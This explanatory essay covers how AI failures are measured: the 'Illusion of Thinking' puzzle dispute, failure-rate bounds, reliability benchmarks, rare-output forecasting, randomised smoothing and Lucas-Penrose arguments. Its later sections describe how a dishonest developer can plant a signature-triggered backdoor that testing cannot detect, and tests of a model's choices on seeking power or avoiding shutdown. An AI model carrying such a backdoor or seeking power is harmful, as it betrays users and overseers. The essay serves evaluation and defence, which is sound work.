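### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known dispute from 2025 involved both impossible questions and limits on output. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

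- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In checker jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
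- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move without tools, and a simulator checked the list. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues gave the main models up to 64,000 tokens per answer and analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping made little difference. The paper suggests that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

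### River crossings with no solution

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. The comment credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing. For N pairs and a boat that holds k people, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The original tests used a three-person boat for larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. The models scored zero on all of them because no correct answer existed.

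Lawsen adds that models lost marks for correctly recognising that there was no solution, but gives no count of these cases. An impossible puzzle can be a fair question if "there is no solution" counts as the right answer, because a model that invents a list of moves has then made a real error. The Apple test didn't allow for "there is no solution" as an answer.

A short program could have found the problem in advance. Six pairs make 12 people, and each person and the boat can be on either of two banks. That gives at most 2¹³ = 8,192 positions, so a computer can search all the legal moves almost instantly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a later study of such puzzles, uses this kind of exhaustive search to verify the solution lengths.

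Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs when they revised their paper. They say they did so because a boat for four is optimal at that size and changes the structure of the problem. This is an odd explanation, because the puzzles had no solution with the boat provided. They also reply that most models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which is a good reply because that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

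### How long the Tower of Hanoi answers were

Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room. At about 10 tokens per move, the complete answers have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Within 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, if the model writes the list once |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

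Lawsen puts the largest possible puzzle at 12 or 13 disks, but by this count 13 is already too many. The instructions also told models to include complete lists of moves in their reasoning, and a model that wrote the 12-disk list both there and in its answer would exceed the limit too.

An earlier draft of the comment assumed that models rewrote the whole list at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks. Readers objected that models do not do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. The correction weakens the argument, because most models failed before nine disks, well within the corrected limit. Lawsen now suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid an overly long answer.

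Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the first mistakes occurred. With eight disks, models typically made their first mistake at around move 40 of 255. Forty moves take about 400 tokens, so the length limit is very unlikely to be the cause. A decision to shorten the answer does not explain an illegal move either.

### Did small slips add up?

The grading counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single illegal move, so even a very accurate model would fail on long enough lists of moves. Lawsen gives the example of a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time, which would complete a 10,000-token answer without error only about 37% of the time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* also models compounding errors to relate a puzzle's solution length to how well a model can learn it.

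A constant error rate per move does not fit the Apple results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it had made a mistake on 0.2% of moves, it would have succeeded about 94% of the time with five disks and 60% of the time with eight. Instead, the researchers found almost no correct solutions in its reasoning at eight disks or more. With 10 disks it made more than 100 correct moves, but with 12 its first mistake came before move 50. The model was therefore more likely to make a mistake early in some larger puzzles, in addition to having more moves in which to make one.

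To test whether random choice of tokens caused the mistakes, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. It did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, where it had previously solved 18%. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model run this way can still make a mistake and carry it into later steps.

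### Tests with other formats and solvable puzzles

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a reliable estimate. A model can therefore produce a correct method and still fail to list the moves. But writing a program and carrying out its steps are different tasks, so this result doesn't show that the test caused the failures. Shojaee and colleagues note that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data.

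*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing experiments. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. When the river-crossing tests included only solvable puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

A system can solve the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs of actors and agents and still fail with three pairs. With 100 pairs, the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and a boat that size makes it easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no rule can be broken. With three pairs and a boat for two, a pair that crosses and returns has achieved nothing, so the player has to separate actors from their agents and check the rule at each step.

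### What survives of the Apple results

The results for six or more pairs on the river, and for 13 or more disks, provide no evidence about the models. The best evidence in the paper is the models' failures on puzzles that were solvable and whose answers fitted within the limit. These include the puzzles with seven to ten disks and smaller puzzles, such as getting three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves, and making four checkers of each colour swap sides, which takes 24.

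It is less clear whether the test caused the failures on Blocks World. The instructions required the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find, and Lawsen suggests that models may have wasted effort looking for it.

These results show that a handful of models from early 2025 could not reliably write out certain long or delicate sequences by themselves. They do not establish the broader conclusion about fundamental barriers. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam that bans software, because they wanted to test reasoning and not just get answers. That is a reasonable aim, but it limits the results to models working without tools. The researchers also concede that a puzzle's difficulty for a model may depend on how often the puzzle appeared in its training data, which would explain why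 a model could make 100 correct moves in one puzzle and only four in another.

### Checks that separate the two kinds of failure

The quickest check is to read the model's raw outputs. A few minutes of reading would have revealed GPT-5.4's error messages and Qwen3.6's empty answers. Testers should also report how many answers the grading program could not read, and whether they counted those answers as wrong. Berriche and colleagues recommend saving every output, so that anyone can apply a different grading rule to the same answers. Any change in the score is then due to the grading. A fault in the instructions or the token limit requires a new run, preferably with only that setting changed.

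Before attributing a failure to the model, the tester can run a known correct answer through the whole test under the same limits. This check would have immediately shown that no model could pass the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi test, because the correct answer is too long, or the river-crossing test with six pairs, because the puzzle has no solution. For puzzles and programs, a computer can often produce the correct answer or show that none exists.

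Expert questions need human reviewers. At least two experts should solve each question before they see the answer key, and the question's writer should have a chance to reply. If they cannot agree, the question should be removed from the test or carry a warning, as the 689 uncertain questions in Zhai and colleagues' version do.

Rechecking only the failures takes less work but biases the score upwards. It saves the most work for a strong model, which has few failures, most of which may be bad questions. For the model in the earlier example that gets 98% of sound questions right, the tester reviews 69 questions instead of 1,000. The bias arises when a model's answer matches a wrong key. Suppose that this happens on 10 of the 50 questions with wrong keys, and that the model gives the right answer to the other 40. Rechecking its failures restores those 40 points but doesn't remove the 10 it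 gained by mistake, so its score is a percentage point too high. If the tester rechecks only one model's failures, that model also gains an unfair advantage over the others. To estimate how many points a model should lose, the tester can review a random sample of the questions it passed in the same way.

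## From one failure to a failure rate

Once testers have ruled out a wrong answer key and a faulty test, a counterexample shows that the system fails on at least one input. How many failures users will see depends on how often they send inputs like that one. If someone wants the system to fail, the number of failures depends on how many inputs that person can try.

Even a system that fails on only one query in a million will fail about a thousand times in a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A tester who tried 10,000 random queries on a system with a one-in-a-million failure rate would have a 99% chance of seeing no failure.

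### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system's true failure rate is q, and a tester draws n independent inputs from the distribution that users' inputs follow. The chance that the system gets all n right is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is close to e⁻³, or about 5%, if q is 3/n, and lower if q is higher. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

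| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. One failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes that failure, the system is a new one, and the count of trials restarts at zero.

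The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Gilmer and colleagues' network for telling two spheres apart made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Its failure rate on such points is therefore at most about 1.5 in 10 million, but a deliberate search still found errors.

Some industries set targets that nobody could confirm by sampling. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that a system meets this target using only a record with no catastrophic errors would take 3 billion flight hours, or a thousand aircraft flying non-stop for more than 340 years. Engineers who work to such targets also need evidence about how the system works.

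Related trials give less information about the failure rate than independent ones. If a tester runs 30 prompts 100 times each, and success depends mostly on the prompt, the 3,000 trials give little more information than 30 independent trials would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then close to 10% instead of 0.1%.

### When someone keeps trying

If each attempt to make a system fail succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

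1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each attempt produces a failure with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p attempts on average. At one cent per query, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts costs about $100 to obtain, which is trivial for a criminal but a lot for a bored teenager.

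Attempts are often not independent. Suppose that one prompt out of 100 always makes a system fail and the other 99 never do. The average failure rate is 1%, so the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts. But the actual chance is 1% if someone picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times, and 100% if they try every prompt once.

Failures can also cluster, for instance while a search tool is down. An attacker who learns from each attempt does better than the formula predicts. The programs that beat KataGo improved over many training games, whereas a program making random moves would almost certainly have lost every time. A provider can lower an attacker's chance of success by blocking an account after a few suspicious queries.

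### Succeeding every time

An attacker needs only one success, but a company that uses an AI agent to handle refunds needs it to succeed with every customer. *τ-bench* measures this consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits programming because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. A customer service agent has no such tests, so the customer receives whatever it does first.

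To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five successes in six runs and k = 4, there are 15 groups of four runs, and 5 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%. That shortcut is too high on average.

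### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to measure how consistently language models solve easy problems. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a "seed" prompt and three variations with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. One prompt shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

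Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. From these, and from other lists of failures and simple exams, they assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts and identified 23 separate skills. They then wrote new seeds, each of which had to meet these conditions:

- It tests only one skill.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four runs. The five were GPT-5.5, two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite) and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7).
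- The task and the failure are easy to explain.
- People can solve it without expert knowledge.
- A failure by a leading model would look absurd, given what the model can otherwise do. Kelly and colleagues call this "Shock Value".

A total of 321 seeds qualified, and the final exam covers 20 of the 23 skills. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed in the final set correctly.

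This filter is much less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which required nearly every screening model to fail. A question qualified if the five models made at least one error in 20 total runs, so a question that each model gets wrong only 3.4% of the time has an even chance of qualifying. But the filter still excludes questions that models almost never get wrong, which probably include most of the easy questions people ask. The scores therefore understate how well models do on easy questions in general.

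The filter may also affect the ranking. The panel had two Gemini models, two Claude models and one OpenAI model, so a question that Gemini or Claude models tend to get wrong had more chances to qualify. This could explain part of OpenAI's lead on the exam.

### The all-four score

The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families on which a model gets all 16 answers right, with four attempts at each of four prompts. According to Faisal, the researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. If they used *τ-bench*'s formula, a family with one wrong answer in its 24 runs would score a third of a point.

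The top five of the 18 models got 96–98% of single attempts right but scored 80.5–92.4% on whole families, averaging 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. All of the top five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires success at least once instead of every time.

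A drop from 98% to 92% or from 96% to 80% may look alarming, but independent errors would have caused a larger one. If each of Astra's answers had a separate 97.8% chance of being right, it would have got 16 in a row right with probability 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. For models that are right 96–98% of the time, independence would give 52–72%. Astra's result is much closer to what other patterns of error would produce:

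| How a model with 97.8% accuracy makes errors | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| All 16 answers are independent | 70% |
| Repeated runs of a prompt always agree, but the four prompts are independent | 91.5% |
| All 16 answers are right or wrong together | 97.8% |
| *Astra's actual score* | *92.4%* |

Astra's errors must therefore be concentrated in a small share of the families, where about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Astra also scored 100% on family pass@4, so repeated runs can't always have agreed. It seems to be almost perfectly reliable on most of these tasks and erratic on a few.

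The size of the drop also depends on the number of attempts. With eight runs per prompt instead of four, every model's score would stay the same or fall, even with no change to the models. The 92.4% figure is useful for comparing models on this exam, but it does not give the chance that Astra will complete a different 16-step task.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96–98% accuracy could fail most tasks with many steps, because small errors compound. If the errors were independent and the model never corrected one, that would happen at about 17 steps with 96% accuracy and 35 steps with 98%. If errors cluster as they do on this exam, more tasks will be free of errors.

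The failure rate also depends on the kind of question. Visual perception errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the prompts include an image. The models were therefore at least 1.9 times as likely to answer wrongly when a prompt included an image. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Someone who uses these models only for text should expect fewer failures of this kind than the overall score implies.

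Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96–98% of the top five models. If a person's errors were independent, that accuracy would give a family score of 21%. But people's errors probably cluster too, and comparing their family score with the models' would require the same person to answer all 16 times.

The scores also have a margin of error, which Rojas says the researchers calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole families. This is the right method because answers within a family are related, so 136 families provide much less evidence than thousands of separate answers would. A rough calculation that counts each family as passed or failed gives a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way for Astra and nearly 7 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

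Google DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and the winning entries may go into later versions. Scores could then fall, as on HLE-Rolling, even if no model had become less reliable.

### Measuring agents

An agent can fail in more ways than a model answering a single question. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and safety concerns how much harm its failures do. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, their measure of consistent outcomes is

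(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The earlier system that always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100 scores 1, and the one that solves each task 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that never solves any task also scores 1, so the measure is of little use without the accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much more. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants from which they used 165 tasks. Rewording the instructions noticeably affected many models, but simulated faults in the agents' tools, introduced with a probability of 20%, mostly did not. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models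 can solve a problem in more ways and vary their approach between runs.

The measures deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, so these results do not mean that new agents fail as often as old ones. A more accurate agent fails less often even if its remaining failures are just as unpredictable. The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software. On *τ-bench*, the researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

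They keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average. Their *τ-bench* experiment is too small to detect rare catastrophes. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and even if all were independent and free of serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 2.3%.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of *τ-bench* in Southeast Asian languages, uses a simpler measure, pass^3 divided by the success rate on single attempts. The system that always solves the same 90 tasks scores 1, and the one with a 90% chance on every task scores 0.81. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and no others also scores 1.

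### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Sampling is impractical for a failure that occurs once in a billion queries, unless the tester learns more from each query than whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues use a query's *elicitation probability*, their term for the chance that the model's response to it shows some unwanted behaviour.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular response gives the chance of that response, even if nobody would ever see it in testing. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad response is

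1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one bad response can be large even if every pᵢ is small. For example, if each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad response, there is a 99% chance of at least one.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities of failure, and a larger set of queries will usually include some with even higher probabilities. To forecast how high, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test set to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to larger sets.

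In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 2:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A tester with 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no bad response, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that produces a bad response about 8% of the time.

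The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It holds if the top of the distribution has a particular common shape, the test set is large enough to reach it, and the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are dangerous because they give developers false confidence.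 The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests concerned the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can reveal the same information in different words. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore ran each query on Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and counted the responses that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

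Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The model's choices in invented scenarios may poorly predict what it would do as an agent.

The method looks useful for extrapolating by a factor of about a hundred. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude but expect it to work for deployments with billions of queries. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extending a line fitted to ten points by six orders of magnitude. They also did not test what happens when the kind of query changes, and attackers change their queries whenever the old ones stop working.

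### Sampling where the failures are

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare failure rate by drawing test inputs from a distribution Q, which favours inputs that seem likely to cause failures, and then correcting for how often those inputs occur in use. Each failure on an input x counts as D(x)/Q(x), where D is the distribution of users' inputs. The estimate is the sum of these values divided by the number of draws.

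Suppose a system fails on half of the inputs that contain a certain rare word, and the word appears in one input per million. The true failure rate is 1 in 2 million. A tester draws 1,000 inputs, half of them containing the word, and sees about 250 failures. Inputs with the word are 500,000 times as common in the test as in use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. The total is 0.0005, and dividing that by the 1,000 inputs gives the true rate. Ordinary sampling would take about 2 million draws to find one failure.

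The tester must know how likely each input is under both distributions, which is rarely possible for real users' messages. Q must also cover every kind of failure. If the system fails on a second rare word that the tester never thought of, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested the approach on small transformers. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token first on prompts drawn from artificial distributions. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the numbers inside the model, and both did better than ordinary sampling. For large models, Jones and colleagues propose using knowledge of what harmful responses look like to estimate their probabilities with less computation, but they leave this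 to later work.

### Certifying a region by adding noise

None of these estimates rules out a failure close to a particular input. A complete verifier can do so for small networks. *Randomised smoothing* works for much larger ones, but it replaces the classifier f with a new classifier g, which runs f on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Smoothed analysis also uses noise, but to help explain why an existing algorithm is usually fast, without changing the algorithm.

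Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and f gives some answer to the noisy input with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g gives that answer to every input within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

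where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. If p is 90%, R is 1.28σ, and if p is 99%, R is 2.33σ. The proof makes no assumptions about how f works, so the size of the network doesn't matter as long as someone can afford to run it many times.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by sampling, and the 3/n bound applies again. If f gives the same answer in 1,000 noisy runs, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is about 2.7σ. If it gives the same answer in 100,000 runs, R grows only to about 4σ. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also lowers p by making the picture harder to recognise.

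On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images within a radius of 0.5. The radius is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, calculated over about 150,000 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread the change evenly could move each value by only about 0.0013, which nobody would notice, but could instead change a few values by more.

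The certificate shows that g's answer stays the same near one input, not that the answer is correct. It doesn't apply to the original classifier. The guarantee also relies on a distance between inputs, which makes sense for colour values but not for words, so versions for text use other kinds of noise, such as deleting or replacing words at random.

### Faults that no efficient test can find

Sampling and searching can both fail to find a fault that someone has planted. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can hide a fault in a classifier so that no efficient test of the classifier's inputs and outputs can detect it. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

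A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Roughly, the altered classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives whatever answer the developer wants. The key holder can slightly change any input so that it contains a valid signature. For anyone else, finding a single input on which the altered and original classifiers differ is as hard as forging a signature.

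Suppose a random input triggers the fault with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸. A tester who tried a billion inputs every second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding it. The sampling bound would still be correct, since the failure rate on ordinary inputs is almost zero. But the key holder needs only one attempt, so neither the measured failure rate nor the number of failed attacks by other people is evidence about the risk from that person.

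Reading the code might reveal a plain signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under further assumptions, that for certain simple kinds of network a developer can hide a fault even from someone who has all the weights and training data. They also showed that a classifier can appear robust under every efficient test even though each of its inputs has a nearby version that triggers an error.

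The theorem shows that such faults are possible, not that any deployed system contains one. It applies when the developer or someone else with access to training is dishonest, so a buyer who worries about this needs evidence about who trained the system and how, as well as test results.

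## What people conclude from constructed failures

A single guaranteed failure does not by itself establish that machines lack an ability humans have, that AI in general is overrated, or that it is too dangerous to use, though people have taken one as evidence for each of these claims.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that the human mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended versions of the argument in two books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out Lucas's reasoning roughly as follows:

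1. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so it corresponds to a formal system S, a set of axioms and rules of proof.
2. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that in effect says "S cannot prove this sentence".
3. If S is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
4. A human can see that G is true, although the machine can never produce it.
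5. The human mind is therefore not this machine, and the same steps work against any other.

Like a diagonal construction, G depends on the system that cannot prove it. Adding G to the axioms produces a new system with its own unprovable sentence, just as patching a solver produces a new solver with its own errors.

The argument goes wrong at step 4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the theorem shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent. A system with enough arithmetic can prove that conditional too. To outdo the machine, a human has to know that S is consistent, and it is very implausible that people can always tell. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960. Lucas replied that people drop their contradictions when they notice them, and that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But needing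 that assumption doesn't make it true, so we could still be inconsistent.

In his 1994 version, Penrose supposes that a system F captures all of his mathematical reasoning. He holds that he knows his reasoning is sound, so F together with the statement "I am F" must also be sound, and he can see that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. But the larger system also captures his reasoning and cannot prove that sentence, so he concludes that the supposition is false. David Chalmers and other critics reject the premise that we know our reasoning is sound. Mathematicians can miss errors for years. For example, nobody found the error in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until 11 years later. Penrose answers that only "unassailable" truths count, a category critics find too vague to test.

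Paul Benacerraf objected on different grounds that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one. The machine's rules may be too complicated for anyone to write down, and then nobody could construct its Gödel sentence.

C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), describes Lucas's argument as "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley played the same trick on Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without self-contradiction, but nobody would infer that they have a mental power he lacks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing had already noted that catching out one machine does not defeat all machines at once, because another machine may get the answer right.

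The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that these arguments fail. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) rejects both Lucas's version and Penrose's. Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, but accepted that his theorems did not prove it.

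### A chess position built to defeat computers

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position it had designed to defeat computers, though humans could solve it. White has only a king and four pawns against Black's queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. According to ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*, the institute hoped to scan the brains of people who solved it quickly, to look for the source of human insight.

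The position is a draw. White's pawns wall in Black's king, queen and rooks, leaving them no legal moves. Black's three bishops can move freely, but they are all on dark squares and White's pawns are all on light ones, so the bishops can never capture a pawn. White only has to keep the king on light squares, where the bishops cannot attack it, and avoid capturing a rook, because that would open the wall. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw.

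A chess engine scores each position in units of roughly one pawn. *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* reports that the engine Stockfish 8 still put Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. The institute also said that White could "even win". In *chess position by roger penrose*, Shah, an International Master who found the draw obvious, spent ten minutes looking for a win and concluded that there wasn't one. Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020) quotes Penrose's own explanation that neither side can win if both play perfectly. In *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?*, Friedel (2017) found neither the position nor the logic of the experiment compelling.

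Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, investigated why such positions are hard for AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. They collected 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on them and other blocked positions. The program had to judge whether each was a win, a draw or a loss. They then retrained it, starting some of its practice games from positions in the collection, without giving it the answers:

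| Practice games started from | Tested on | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The normal opening position only | All 53 | 4% |
| The normal opening position and the collection | All 53 | 96% |
| 36 positions picked at random | The other 17 | 88% |
| 36 positions, excluding the 2017 position and its variations | Those 17 | 12% |

Practice on these positions removed most of the failures, so the failures are not evidence of an ability that computers cannot have. Zahavy and colleagues say that nothing about the puzzles is "incomputable". But the last row shows that AlphaZero had not learned a general idea of a blocked position that it could apply to a new kind of wall. The puzzle exposed a real weakness in the program, though a much narrower one than the institute had in mind.

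Other engines did better without special training. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8 evaluated 32% of the collection correctly and Stockfish 15 evaluated 57% correctly. AlphaZero reached 45% with fuller training and a longer search. These engines are several years old, so current ones may do better. A web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, scored the 2017 position correctly when Black had one bishop instead of three, but not with two.

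### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses a distinction from psychology and linguistics between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. So when they drop their toys, the cause is probably poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

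The distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee with people who taught it sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that it lacked the ability.

Firestone recommends removing such obstacles before comparing people with machines, and describes two experiments that gave one side some of the other's handicaps. Image classifiers receive exact pixel values, while people see a picture through imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues therefore passed pictures through a model of the human retina before giving them to the networks, and searched for changes that would fool those networks. They altered a picture of a cat until the networks labelled it a dog, and people who saw it only briefly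 called it a dog too.

The second experiment used patterns that look like noise to people but that a classifier confidently labels as, for example, a crossword puzzle. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot output "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar list, the people chose the classifier's label more often than chance.

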